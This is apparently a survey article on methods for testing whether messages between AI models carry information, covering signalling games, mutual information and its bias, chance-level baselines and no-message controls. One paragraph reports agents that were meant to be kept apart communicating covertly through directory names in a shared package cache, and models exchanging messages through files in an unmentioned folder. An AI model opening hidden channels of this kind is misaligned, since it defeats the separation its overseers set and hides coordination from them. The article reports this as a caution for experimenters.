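# Testing whether messages between AI models carry information: baselines, controls and tasks

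## What it means for a message to carry information

Two AI models can work on a task together if one, the sender, passes messages to the other, the receiver. The channel between them may carry symbols, ordinary text or a model's internal numbers. Researchers who build such pairs usually report that the receiver scores higher with the channel than without it, but the improvement may not come from the content of the messages. Methods for checking this draw on philosophy, game theory, experiments with small neural networks that invent a code, and recent work on language models.

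Adding a channel between two models can make the receiver more accurate even when the messages it gets were produced for other questions. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) linked two Qwen language models, each with roughly half a billion parameters, and tested the pair on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The receiver alone answered 41.04% correctly and the sender alone 42.09%. With the channel, the receiver reached 54.52%. *Draft-KV* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reran the released system but gave the receiver, for each question, a message that the sender had produced for a different one. Accuracy was 54.10%, compared with 54.52% with the right messages and 39.08% with no channel in that set-up, so nearly all of the 15-point gain remained.

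Several things besides content could produce such a gain, most obviously training. Fu and colleagues kept both models fixed and joined them with an additional network, which they trained on 500,000 general examples. That network has 478 million adjustable parameters, almost as many as either model, so it could learn to make the receiver better at answering questions regardless of what the sender provides. They tested part of this explanation by fine-tuning the receiver without a sender, which raised its score to 47.65%, about half of the gain. Extra computation may help too. When they used a copy of the receiver as the sender, the score was 52.52%, although a copy has no knowledge that the original lacks. They took the last two points as a sign that a different sender contributes something of its own. That is possible, but it would account for only two of the thirteen points gained.

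The receiver may also need some message in the channel without using its content. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) examined a system in which copies of one model pass internal states to each other. On medical questions, overwriting the message with zeros lowered the receiver's score by 14.7 points. Substituting a real message from another question lowered it by 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. A comparison with zeros alone would have made the content of the messages seem to contribute a lot.

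Researchers have disagreed about how much a gain in reward from adding a channel proves. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, reasoned that if the reward rises, the agents must be using the channel to transmit some kind of information. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, are more cautious because a channel also adds capacity to the networks, which may help them learn on its own. The results of swapping messages in the Qwen experiment support the cautious view. The receiver may also have already known or guessed the answer to any single question.

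### The signalling game

Defining communication without reference to language or intentions makes it easier to say what is missing in such cases. The usual starting point is a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a message to a receiver, who sees only the message and then chooses an act. Both get the same payoff, which depends on whether the act fits the state. *Convention for One* (2026) sets out the simplest version, which has two states, two messages and two acts. Both players get 1 if the act matches the state and 0 otherwise.

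The standard illustration is the story of Paul Revere, which Lepore and Stone retell in *David Lewis on Convention*. The sexton of a Boston church knows whether British troops are coming by land or by sea, and Revere, who must prepare the defence, can see only the lanterns in the belfry. If both men use one lantern for land and two for sea, Revere always prepares the right defence. The reverse code works just as well if both follow it. If the sexton follows one code and Revere the other, every defence goes to the wrong place. The lanterns have meaning only because the two men's rules match. Lewis called a pair of rules that always produces the right act a signalling system.

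The same game also has stable outcomes in which messages carry no information. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, gives an example with three states, of which the third is the most probable. The sender sends signal 1 in every state, and the receiver performs act 3 after every signal. Neither gains by changing alone, because the receiver learns nothing from the signal and so does best with the act that suits the most probable state, while the sender cannot affect the receiver's act by sending a different signal. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) states that every game with costless messages has an uninformative equilibrium of this kind, which economists call babbling.

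Signals can vary without carrying information about the state. Skyrms describes populations in which all receivers perform the same act, while some senders always send signal 1 and others always send signal 2, whatever the state. An observer would see varied messages and, if the state that suits this act occurred nine times in ten, a 90% success rate.

Learning does not reliably remove these outcomes. Skyrms reports that when two states are equally likely, almost every starting population reaches a signalling system under a standard model of evolution, which can also represent simple forms of learning. If one state is more likely than the other, some populations settle into pooling. With three states, some populations end in partial pooling even when the states are equally likely. The sender then uses one signal for two of the states and so transmits only part of what it knows. If sending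 and listening both carry a payoff penalty, pooling can become more stable, since anyone who deviates from it does strictly worse.

### Measuring information in bits

Partial pooling calls for a measure with degrees. Mutual information is the standard one: it expresses how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a state S and a message M,

I(S; M) = Σ p(s, m) × log₂ [ p(s, m) / ( p(s) × p(m) ) ]

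The sum runs over every combination of state and message. The term p(s, m) is the frequency of a combination, and p(s) × p(m) is the frequency it would have if state and message were unrelated. In that case every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the sum is 0. The result is in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats if they are natural logarithms. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

Take two equally likely states and a sender with two symbols, *a* for state 1 and *b* for state 2. If the sender never errs, each correct combination occurs half the time, twice as often as it would by accident. The logarithm of 2 is 1, so the total is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit, which is all the uncertainty there was. Now let the sender use the right symbol only 90% of the time, with errors equally common in both states:

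| State | Symbol | Frequency | Frequency if unrelated | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 × log₂ 1.8 = 0.382 |
| 1 | b | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 × log₂ 0.2 = −0.116 |
| 2 | a | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 × log₂ 0.2 = −0.116 |
| 2 | b | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 × log₂ 1.8 = 0.382 |

The total is about 0.53 bits. An error rate of one in ten removes almost half of the information because the receiver cannot tell which messages are wrong. In the partial pooling case with three equally likely states, the same formula gives 0.92 bits out of a possible 1.58, and the receiver can act correctly at most two times in three. Complete pooling gives 0 bits, however often the receiver happens to be right.

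Mutual information does not measure success. A sender that chose the wrong symbol nine times in ten would also convey 0.53 bits, because a receiver that knew this could reverse each symbol. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) describes an extreme case in which the sender's signals identify each state exactly, but the receiver responds to each with the worst possible act. The signals still have the same informational content as those in a pair that never fails.

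### Three kinds of channel

Some researchers start with neural networks that share no language, give the sender a fixed set of meaningless symbols, and train both networks on a common reward so that a code can form. Lazaridou and Baroni describe one such code in which the message for pizza was 5261 2250 5211, where the first symbol referred to food and the second to baked food. Other researchers let the networks exchange a list of continuous numbers. This makes training easier because corrections can pass from the receiver back through the message to the sender, but it also makes the two networks more like a single larger one. Lazaridou and Baroni hold that restricting messages to discrete symbols makes such an experiment a genuine case of two agents.

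Language models can exchange text, and Fu and colleagues also tested their Qwen pair this way. The sender wrote a short analysis of each question, the receiver read it along with the question, and accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 49.48%. Unlike the symbols of an invented code, words have meanings before the experiment begins. *Reasoning in Reference Games* treats communication with such words as a signalling game whose signals already have a conventional meaning. It is very convenient that people can read the messages, but a relevant message doesn't prove that the receiver used it.

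The remaining kind is the latent message, which consists of numbers from inside a model. Wu and colleagues survey the main forms. A model represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers called an embedding. A method called CIPHER sends blends of embeddings, so the message keeps alternatives that the sender would have discarded if it had written a single word. Hidden states are the numbers a model computes at each layer on the way to an answer, and a method called Interlat sends those from the last layer. Other systems, including the one in the Qwen experiment, send KV caches.

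A KV cache stores the keys and values that a language model computes as it processes text. A transformer, the usual design for such models, splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. In each layer, it computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When the model reaches a later token, it computes a third list, the query, and compares it with the keys of the tokens so far. It then mixes those tokens' values, giving most weight to the tokens whose keys match the query best. Keys and values for earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so storing them saves the model from computing them again. The model first fills the cache by processing the whole prompt, then adds an entry for each token it writes.

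*Think Before You Speak* (2026) gives the dimensions of such a cache for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters: 36 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values, and 128 numbers per key or value. The cache therefore holds 73,728 numbers per token, or about 12.5 million for a question of 170 tokens. It can hold a lot of information, but its size is not evidence that any of that information affects the answer.

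If sender and receiver are copies of the same model, the receiver can use the sender's cache directly. Different models generally need a learned conversion, as *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains. The connecting network in *Cache-to-Cache* takes both models' caches as input and adds its output to the receiver's own cache. It can therefore learn a correction that improves the answers using only the receiver's cache, which would explain why messages from other questions hurt the answers so little. Latent relay leaves no transcript that a person could read, as Cheng and colleagues note, so checking this requires experiments.

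### The reference game

The best-known experiment built on Lewis's idea is the reference game. In a version that Lazaridou and Baroni describe, the sender network receives two photographs, for example of a dog and a car, with one marked as the target, and sends one symbol. The receiver network gets the symbol and the same photographs in random order, and picks one. Both networks receive a reward if the receiver picks the target. In Lewis's terms, the state is which photograph is the target, and the act is the receiver's choice. The random order makes a code for "left" and "right" useless.

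*Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) presents the general pattern of the game. The sender sees only the target image, and the receiver must find it among several other images, called distractors. In other versions, the receiver reconstructs the target, asks the sender for more information before choosing, or works from text while the sender works from pictures.

Agents in a reference game only send messages, receive them and choose, so Lowe and colleagues accept the success rate as an adequate measure of communication there. It is weaker evidence of what the messages mean. The photographs in the dog-and-car game come from about 500 categories, but as Lazaridou and Baroni point out, a sender might need only two symbols, rather than hundreds of names, if it compared the brightness of patches in the two images.

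### Three separate questions

Shea and colleagues observe that whether a message contains information depends only on how often each state occurs and on the sender's rule for choosing signals. A researcher can therefore determine this without looking at the receiver. A sender shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does.

If the receiver uses the information in a message, its behaviour must change when the message changes. This is called positive listening. A sender can produce informative messages even when they have no effect on the receiver. Lowe and colleagues trained agents on simple games and found that an agent's messages gave information about its own next action but did not influence the other agent.

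Success at a task does not show that a message carries information about the intended concept. Even in the Revere story, as Lepore and Stone remark, a single lantern could mean that the British are coming by land, or could be an instruction to prepare the land defences. With trained networks, what the message conveys can be much further from the intended concept. Lazaridou and Baroni report that two networks Bouchacourt and Baroni trained on the photograph game did nearly as well on patches of random noise, which contain no dogs or cars, as on the training pictures.

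On one view, from Shea and colleagues, a signal is about the states that explain why sender and receiver keep using it. A vervet monkey's alarm call means "snake" because responding to it has helped when there were snakes, even if most of the calls are false alarms. For neural networks, the explanation is reward during training, and they can earn that reward by signalling a difference in brightness between pictures as well as by signalling that a picture shows a car. Concept games make such shortcuts harder by showing sender and receiver different examples of the same category, so that describing one picture is not enough.

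## Chance level for accuracy and for mutual information

A receiver that picks at random among N equally likely candidates is right 1/N of the time. In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026) had two language models from different companies play a reference game. The receiver chose from 8 candidates in one version and 20 in another, so chance accuracy was 12.5% and 5%. They compared the pair's accuracy with a measured score for play without a shared code, because 1/N is correct only if nothing apart from the message makes one candidate a better guess than another.

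### Guessing without a message

Suppose that one of eight objects is the target in 40% of rounds and the other seven share the rest equally, at about 8.6% each. A receiver that always picks the most common object is right 40% of the time, as in the pooling equilibria that Skyrms described. A receiver that guesses each object as often as it is the target scores 0.4² + 7 × 0.086², or 21%. Uniform guessing scores 12.5%. Yauney and Mimno (2024) prove in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* that it scores 1/N however uneven the frequencies are. But training rewards a receiver for learning the frequencies, so the chance level here is 40%.

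More generally, let x stand for everything the receiver sees apart from the message, such as the question and the candidates. The best score it can reach without a message is

A₀ = Σ p(x) × max p(c | x)

For each x, the receiver picks the candidate c that is most likely to be the target, and the sum averages its success over all x. If the question fits only four of the eight candidates in half of the rounds, the receiver is right one time in four in those rounds and one time in eight in the others, or 18.75% of the time overall. If it can rule out three implausible candidates in every round, it is right 20% of the time.

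Nobody knows these probabilities for a real set of questions, but training a model on the answer options alone gives an estimate. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They tested it on the answer options of questions they had kept out of training. They withheld the question text throughout, as well as the images in MMMU-Pro, a test of visual questions.

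| Benchmark | Options | 1/N | Score from the options alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50% | 83% |

Adding options doesn't necessarily make guessing harder. For MMLU-Pro, GPT-4 Turbo wrote more wrong answers for exam questions like those in MMLU. This cut 1/N from 25% to 10%, yet the score from the options alone rose slightly, presumably because the machine-written answers are easy to recognise. Without the additional training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. The higher score, with training, is therefore the safer chance level for a receiver trained on similar questions, and even that may be too low, since a different classifier might find more cues. But as Chandak and colleagues point out, a model that also sees the question need not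 use such cues.

*BenchMarker* (2026) gives an example of how a model can answer a multiple-choice question from the options alone. The options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or because it notices that the other three do not degrade and infers that the question is about recycling. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) treats this difference as important for judging a benchmark, because inferring the question is a real ability. In a test of communication, both strategies raise the chance level because neither needs a message. Options of the same kind, such as four drinks, would remove the odd-one-out cue.

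The chance level can also vary from question to question. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) notes that a badly built question about a video can have one option that is far more probable than the rest before anyone watches the video. A single accuracy figure hides such questions. For a sender and receiver, it would help to report separately the rounds in which the receiver cannot narrow down the candidates without the message. Shuffling the order of the candidates guards against a preference for a particular position, such as the first. Training agents without a channel measures the chance level more directly, but calculating it takes little work and shows roughly what result to expect from that measurement.

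### Scores below chance

A receiver can also score less than 1/N, because researchers commonly count an answer as wrong if their software cannot find a choice in the receiver's output. A receiver that guesses among four options but gives a readable answer only half the time then scores 12.5% instead of 25%. Cheng and colleagues used this rule, and Mistral-Nemo-12B scored between 13% and 15% on the four-option ARC-Challenge questions with both the right and the mismatched messages. These absolute scores are a poor measure of how much science the model knows.

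A mismatched message can also mislead the receiver and push its accuracy below chance. In another of their tests, the receiver answered four-option questions about a short paragraph that only the sender had read. Simple uninformed rules reached 28.6% on these questions, slightly above 1/N. Depending on the run, the receiver got 23 to 33 of 500 answers right when the message was overwritten with zeros, and 26 to 31 when it was mismatched. Both scores are about 6%, but for different reasons. With zeros, only about a quarter of the outputs contained a readable answer, and about a quarter of those were correct, as expected from guessing. With mismatched messages, about 98% of the outputs were readable, but nearly all of them were wrong.

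The receiver was apparently using the wrong message. In a similar test with lists of facts instead of paragraphs, about 64% of its answers were the ones the mismatched message supported. With four evenly used labels, an answer copied from another question would be right one time in four by accident, so copying pushes a score below chance only if the answers in the mismatched messages coincide with the correct ones less often than that. It is therefore worth reporting the number of readable answers alongside the accuracy, and treating a mismatched message as possible misinformation when setting a chance level.

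### Testing a score against luck

Even with the right chance level, a receiver that guesses will sometimes do well. Suppose it gets 20 out of 100 rounds right with 8 equally likely candidates, when chance is 12.5%. If the rounds are independent, the number of correct guesses follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of at least k correct out of n is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n

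C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j rounds are correct. For n = 100, p = 1/8 and k = 20, the sum is 0.022, which is below the conventional 5% threshold. A guesser would do this well about once in 45 attempts.

The result depends heavily on p. If the receiver could rule out three implausible candidates in each round, chance would be 20%, and a guesser would get 20 or more right 54% of the time. A significance test can't correct for a chance level that was set too low.

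Training a pair of agents from several random starting points and reporting the best run also makes a high score by chance more likely. If a single guesser has probability F of getting fewer than k answers right, ten independent guessers all do so with probability F¹⁰, so the best of them gets at least k right with probability 1 − F¹⁰. For k = 20, this is 1 − 0.978¹⁰, or 0.20.

| Correct out of 100 | Probability for one guesser | Probability for the best of ten |
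|---|---|---|
| 18 | 7.0% | 51.8% |
| 19 | 4.0% | 33.8% |
| 20 | 2.2% | 20.0% |
| 21 | 1.1% | 10.8% |
| 22 | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| 23 | 0.3% | 2.6% |

A single run needs 19 correct answers to pass the 5% threshold, and the best of ten runs needs 23. The best of ten guessers gets 17.8% right on average, so 17.8% is a fairer baseline for the best run than 12.5%.

Yauney and Mimno measured how often this matters when researchers try many prompts and keep the best. They gave six language models, each with about 7 billion parameters, up to 200 prompts for each of 16 tasks. Of the 288 best scores, 255 were above the usual chance level, but 56 of those were no higher than the score expected from the best of as many random guessers as there were prompts. Tests with more questions reduce the problem. On a test of 100 two-option questions, the best of ten random guessers scores 57.5% on average, but with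 1,000 questions it would take more than 10,000 guessers to reach that average.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Runs on the same questions may make the same mistakes. If they do, the best of ten is less likely to score high by chance than the formula implies, so the formula is too strict. A cleaner solution is to choose the best run on one set of rounds and score it on new ones, where the test for a single run applies. Researchers should also report how many runs they tried. In a sample of 20 papers from a 2023 conference, Yauney and Mimno found three that reported the best score over several prompts, and only one of those gave the number of attempts.

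Selection does not explain every good run. Anand and colleagues found that some of their pairs established a code and others did not. A run with 80 correct out of 100 is also far beyond what the best of ten guessers could achieve.

### Why unrelated variables seem to share information

Mutual information also has a chance level, which is above zero. Suppose a sender sees two concepts ten times each and chooses symbol *a* or *b* by tossing a coin. It might send *a* six times for one concept and four times for the other. The mutual information calculated from these frequencies is 0.02 nats, although the true value is 0. The opposite split would give the same estimate. Because the estimate can never be negative, chance errors in different samples do not cancel out.

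In an extreme case, a sender chooses at random among ten messages in each of 1,000 rounds, and every round has a different picture. Each picture occurs with only one message, so the picture appears to determine the message completely. If the messages are equally frequent, the estimated mutual information is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, the most that ten messages can carry.

Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the size of the error from entropy. The entropy H of a variable is its uncertainty, −Σ p × ln p, and mutual information is H(M) + H(C) − H(M, C), where M is the message, C is the concept and H(M, C) is the entropy of the pair. An entropy estimated from n samples of a variable with k possible values is too low by about (k − 1)/(2n). With *a* messages and *b* concepts, the pair has *ab* possible values, so its entropy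 is the most underestimated of the three, and it enters with a minus sign. Adding up the errors gives

bias ≈ [ −(a − 1) − (b − 1) + (ab − 1) ] / (2n) = (a − 1)(b − 1) / (2n) nats

With 10 messages, 30 concepts and 1,000 samples, a random sender produces an estimated mutual information of roughly 9 × 29 / 2,000, or about 0.13 nats (0.19 bits).

This is a first approximation for large samples, and it can fail badly when there are few samples relative to the number of combinations. One of the games that Anand and colleagues used had 4,096 possible objects and 4,096 possible messages. With 1,000 rounds, the formula would give a bias of more than 8,000 nats, but an estimate from 1,000 rounds cannot exceed ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. *Beyond Maximum Likelihood* (2014) proves that when both variables have the same number of values, the samples needed for a reliable estimate grow with the square of that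 number. Bâ recommends the correction for up to 200 samples and finds that it makes little difference from 500 on, but the simulations used tables with at most 12 combinations. With 10 messages and 30 concepts, the bias at 500 samples is still 0.26 nats.

The formula also assumes that every combination of message and concept can occur. If the sender always uses the same message for a given concept, only 30 of the 300 combinations appear, one per concept, and the same derivation gives a bias of −0.0045 nats. Subtracting 0.13 nats from the estimate would then make a consistent code look less informative than it is.

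### Shuffling and adjusting

Shuffling the labels avoids most of these assumptions. The researcher lists the message and the concept of each round in two columns, leaves the messages in place, and puts the concepts in a random order. This removes any real connection between the columns but keeps each message and each concept as frequent as before. The researcher computes the mutual information after each of, say, 999 shuffles. The average of these values estimates what chance alone produces. The result passes the 5% threshold if fewer than 50 of the 1,000 values, counting the real one, are at least as high as the real one.

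A quicker test uses the fact that 2n times the estimate follows a chi-square distribution with (a − 1)(b − 1) degrees of freedom when message and concept are unrelated. In the example with 10 messages and 30 concepts, the estimate would have to exceed about 0.15 nats to pass. Bâ shows that subtracting the bias does not change the result of this test, because the threshold moves by the same amount. However, the chi-square distribution is a large-sample approximation, and 1,000 rounds spread over 300 combinations leave only about three in each, so shuffling is safer.

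A significant result can still be very small, and raw estimates are hard to compare between experiments with different numbers of messages. Adjusted mutual information addresses this. It comes from research on clustering, where it compares two ways of dividing the same data into groups. Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, apply it to messages and concepts:

AMI(M, C) = ( I(M; C) − E[I] ) / ( max(H(M), H(C)) − E[I] )

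E[I] is the expected mutual information after random shuffling. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) explains that it can be calculated exactly because shuffling changes only the joint entropy of messages and concepts, not their separate entropies, H(M) and H(C). The adjusted score is 1 if messages and concepts match one to one and about 0 if they are unrelated. It can be slightly negative when the estimated mutual information is below E[I].

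If the estimate in the running example is 0.50 nats and the 30 concepts are equally frequent, H(C) is ln 30, or 3.40, and the adjusted value is (0.50 − 0.13) / (3.40 − 0.13), or 0.11. With only ten messages, the best possible code would use each message for three concepts and score 0.66. Some researchers use a different maximum in the denominator. *FastAMI* (2023), for example, uses the average of the two entropies instead of the larger one, which would raise that best score to 0.80. Adjusted values are therefore comparable only if they use the same version of the formula, and it helps to state the highest value the available messages allow.

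The adjustment can greatly change our assessment of a code. Mu and Goodman trained pairs of networks on pictures of coloured shapes. The receiver judged separately whether each picture was a target, so chance accuracy was 50%. In a reference game, the receivers were 97% accurate, but the adjusted mutual information between messages and concepts was only 0.04. In a concept game, accuracy was 88% and the adjusted value was 0.66. The messages in the reference game were evidently useful, but the sender used so many different ones for the same concept that they were hardly more consistent than shuffled messages.

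### Latent messages

None of this works directly for latent messages. No two of them are likely to be identical, so counting combinations would produce the same illusion as the 1,000 different pictures. A common alternative is to train a decoder, a small model that predicts some fact X about the sender from its message. If the decoder gives the true value of X a probability q, its loss on that example is −ln q. On average this loss cannot be smaller than the uncertainty about X that remains once the message is known, so

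I(M; X) ≥ H(X) − average loss

Suppose X is whether the sender's own answer is correct, and that this is true half the time, so H(X) is 0.69 nats. A decoder that always gives the true value of X a probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.36 nats, so the message carries at least 0.69 − 0.36 = 0.33 nats about X. It may carry more, because a better decoder might extract information this one misses. This reasoning requires testing the decoder on new examples, since it could have memorised the ones it was trained on. Even then, the average loss on a small test set can be off by luck.

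Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, apply this approach to KV caches, mainly to decode whether the sender's answer is correct. They train and test the decoder on different parts of the data in turn, and compare the result with the one they get after shuffling the labels. They treat the estimates as lower bounds for their sample, not as measurements of all the information in the message.

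There is also a mathematical limit on measuring the total amount of information. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that a lower bound that holds with high confidence for every possible distribution cannot exceed roughly the logarithm of the number of samples, which is about 6 nats for 500 samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives the same result in another form: the number of samples must grow exponentially with the information. Confirming 20 nats would therefore take hundreds of millions of samples. This limit hardly matters for a yes-or-no fact, which carries at most 0.69 nats. The main risk there is that a weak decoder or too few samples can give an estimate near zero for a message that does contain the fact.

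## Comparing with agents that cannot communicate

A message can contain a fact without improving the pair's performance, so researchers compare the pair's score with the score in a no-message condition. They can create this condition by training a separate pair that never has a working channel, or by taking a pair trained with a channel and cutting it at test time. Cutting the channel avoids training a second pair, but it can make messages that carry no information look useful.

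Suppose a receiver sees a number x between −1 and 1 and must choose A if x is positive and B if it is negative. The sender sends the message m = 1 in every round of training, and the receiver learns to choose A whenever x + 2m − 2 is above zero. With m = 1, this rule is always right. If a researcher cuts the channel, so that m = 0, the sum is never above zero and the receiver always chooses B. If A and B are correct equally often, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, even though the message never varied and so carried no information.

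This is an example of distribution shift. A network learns to handle the kinds of inputs it was trained on, which may not include empty messages. This probably explains why so few answers were readable when Cheng and colleagues overwrote latent messages with zeros. The risk is smaller when language models exchange text, because a prompt without a message is still an ordinary prompt.

Cutting the channel after training also gives the agents no chance to adapt. A separate pair trained without a channel can learn the best strategy for acting without messages, so it is the right comparison for measuring what a channel adds. Both pairs need the same amount of training, and each condition needs several runs because results vary from run to run.

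### Agents that already do well without messages

*Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2019) is an early example of separate training. In its game, one agent sees a fruit and the other sees two tools. They take turns either picking a tool, which ends the game, or continuing and sending one of ten symbols. Both get a reward if the chosen tool is the better one for that fruit. For the no-message condition, Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced every message with the same fixed one in both training and testing. The muted agents therefore had the same network architecture as the others and did not receive an unfamiliar message in testing.

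The muted agents scored 84.8%, compared with about 50% for guessing, because some tools are better than others for most fruits. The agent that saw the tools made the choice in more than 99% of games, and it picked the tool that was more useful on average. With messages, the score was 96.9%, so only 12 of the 47 points gained over guessing depended on having a channel. These averages include only training runs that passed 85% on validation data, so they don't represent typical runs.

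When Bouchacourt and Baroni let one agent from a trained pair play with a copy of itself, the score fell to 67%. The two agents in a pair had developed different codes, so the messages were unfamiliar to the agent receiving them. Muted agents score well above 67%, so anyone who treated that figure as the score without communication would overestimate the benefit of messages, putting it at about 30 points.

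Muted agents can also find another way to communicate. When Bouchacourt and Baroni gave the agents a memory of earlier turns, the muted pairs' score rose from 84.8% to 88.5%. Some pairs had learned to use the decision to continue as a signal. For example, the agent with the tools would continue if the first tool had a round end, and its partner could use this information. Pairs with both memory and messages scored 97.4%. That gain of 8.9 points understates the value of communication, because some of the muted pairs were communicating too.

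Language models have more routes of this kind. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident from July 2026 in which agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart discovered that they could leave messages in the directory names of a shared package cache. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. In one of their own experiments, Eichhorn and colleagues gave agents no messaging tools but left a note from a fictitious agent in a shared folder that the instructions did not mention. Several models began to exchange messages through files. No model tried to do so when the folder was empty. Researchers who run a no-message condition with such agents therefore need to check everything the agents can write to and read from.

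### Agents with competing interests

The no-message score can sometimes be calculated without a second round of training. In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) gave the sender a random target on a circle. The receiver's target lay a fixed angle away, but the receiver saw only the sender's message. It then chose a point, and each agent's loss was the distance from that point to its own target. If the message carries no information, every distance from 0° to 180° is equally likely, so each agent's average loss is 90°. This calculation is possible only because the receiver sees nothing except the message.

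When the targets coincided, the agents communicated well. The gain from communicating shrank as the targets moved apart, and at 120° it was erratic and negligible. Earlier experiments had suggested that agents with competing interests would not learn to communicate at all.

The total loss can fall below the no-channel baseline even when one agent does worse. With messages made of continuous numbers and targets 120° apart, the receiver often found its own target almost exactly. The sender then lost about 120°, more than the 90° it would have lost without a channel, although the total was well below the baseline of 180°. Noukhovitch and colleagues call this manipulation, and count a result as communication only if both agents benefit. When agents' interests differ, researchers should therefore compare each agent's loss with its loss in the no-message condition.

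Noukhovitch and colleagues also studied a negotiation game in which two agents divide a set of items. Adding a language channel left the rewards almost unchanged. To find out why, they let each agent choose which parts of its proposal to reveal. The agent that moved second revealed its proposals, but the first, which already took most of the reward without messages, hid everything. They then changed the rule for ending the game, which removed the first agent's advantage, and both agents did better with the language channel than without it. When a channel brings no gain, the reason can therefore be that one agent had no reason to communicate, rather than that the agents could not learn to use it.

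### Extra capacity and shared randomness

A gain over a well-designed no-message condition proves that the channel helped, but perhaps not because of what the messages said. The channel may add parameters, so it helps to keep the whole network in place and feed it a fixed message. The channel may also make training easier. For instance, an agent without memory could use its partner's replies as a reminder of what it said earlier. In the fruit-and-tools game, messages added 12.1 points without memory and 8.9 with it. Such reminders may explain part of the difference, though the signals that the muted agents found would also reduce the second figure.

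Even a random message can help if both agents know it. Suppose two guards watch two gates and can stop a thief only together. The thief knows their habits, but not where they are tonight. If they always guard the same gate, the thief uses the other one. If each tosses a coin, they are both at the thief's gate one time in four, and they can't do better without a shared signal. If one tosses a coin and tells the other the result, they always go to the same gate and stop the thief half the time. The message doubles their success, even though it contains no information about where the thief will go. A coin that both guards could see would work just as well. To test for this effect, a researcher can replace the messages with a random signal that both agents receive.

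*When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio et al., 2026) compared several channels, including random numbers. Two copies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, played four standard games in which each player either cooperates or defects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player always scores higher by defecting, and in the Harmony game by cooperating. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating is best if the other player also cooperates, while in Snowdrift the best choice is the opposite of the other player's. The agents stayed silent, wrote in English, or were told to communicate by sending ten numbers. In the control conditions, they produced ten numbers for no stated purpose or received numbers from a random number generator.

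The numbers were either decimal or hexadecimal, which made eight conditions. Buscemi and colleagues told each agent to be cooperative or selfish and tested all three pairings. For each game, they ran every combination of pairing and condition 50 times with a single round and 20 times with ten rounds, for totals of 1,200 and 480 runs.

The numbers that agents sent as messages were clearly not random. In the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, decimal messages had an entropy of 0.39, compared with 0.96 for numbers without a purpose and 0.98 for injected numbers, on a scale where 1 means that all numbers are equally common. But low entropy can also result from repetition. In the ten-round Harmony game, 83% of the numbers sent were 5, the payoff for mutual cooperation.

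In single-round Snowdrift, the channel made no visible difference to behaviour. In the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, English messages increased cooperation between two selfish agents but reduced it when only one was selfish. For the ten-round games, Buscemi and colleagues correlated round-by-round cooperation in each condition with that in the English condition. The correlation was highest for decimal messages, at 0.486, and they took this as a sign that such messages partly support coordination. However, it was 0.435 for silence, and a difference of 0.05 between ten-round series is weak evidence.

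In ten-round Snowdrift, agents cooperated substantially more in the last round when they exchanged hexadecimal messages than when they were silent. Cooperation was also higher than in silence when the numbers came from a random number generator, so numbers in the prompt can change behaviour even if nobody chose them. With only the silent condition for comparison, the effect of the hexadecimal messages would have looked like successful communication.

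### Debate and equal computation

The largest body of evidence on extra computation concerns debate between language models. Several agents, usually copies of one model, answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. After a few rounds, they vote. A debate of three agents over three rounds produces nine answers, so comparing it with a single answer measures the effect of the extra computation as well as the effect of the messages.

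Voting alone can raise accuracy substantially. If each agent has a 60% chance of choosing the right one of two answers and their errors are independent, a majority of five is right 68% of the time and a majority of nine 73%. Agents can also improve their answers by revising them without input from others. A fair test therefore compares debate with a vote among independent answers, or with agents that revise their own answers as often as the debaters do.

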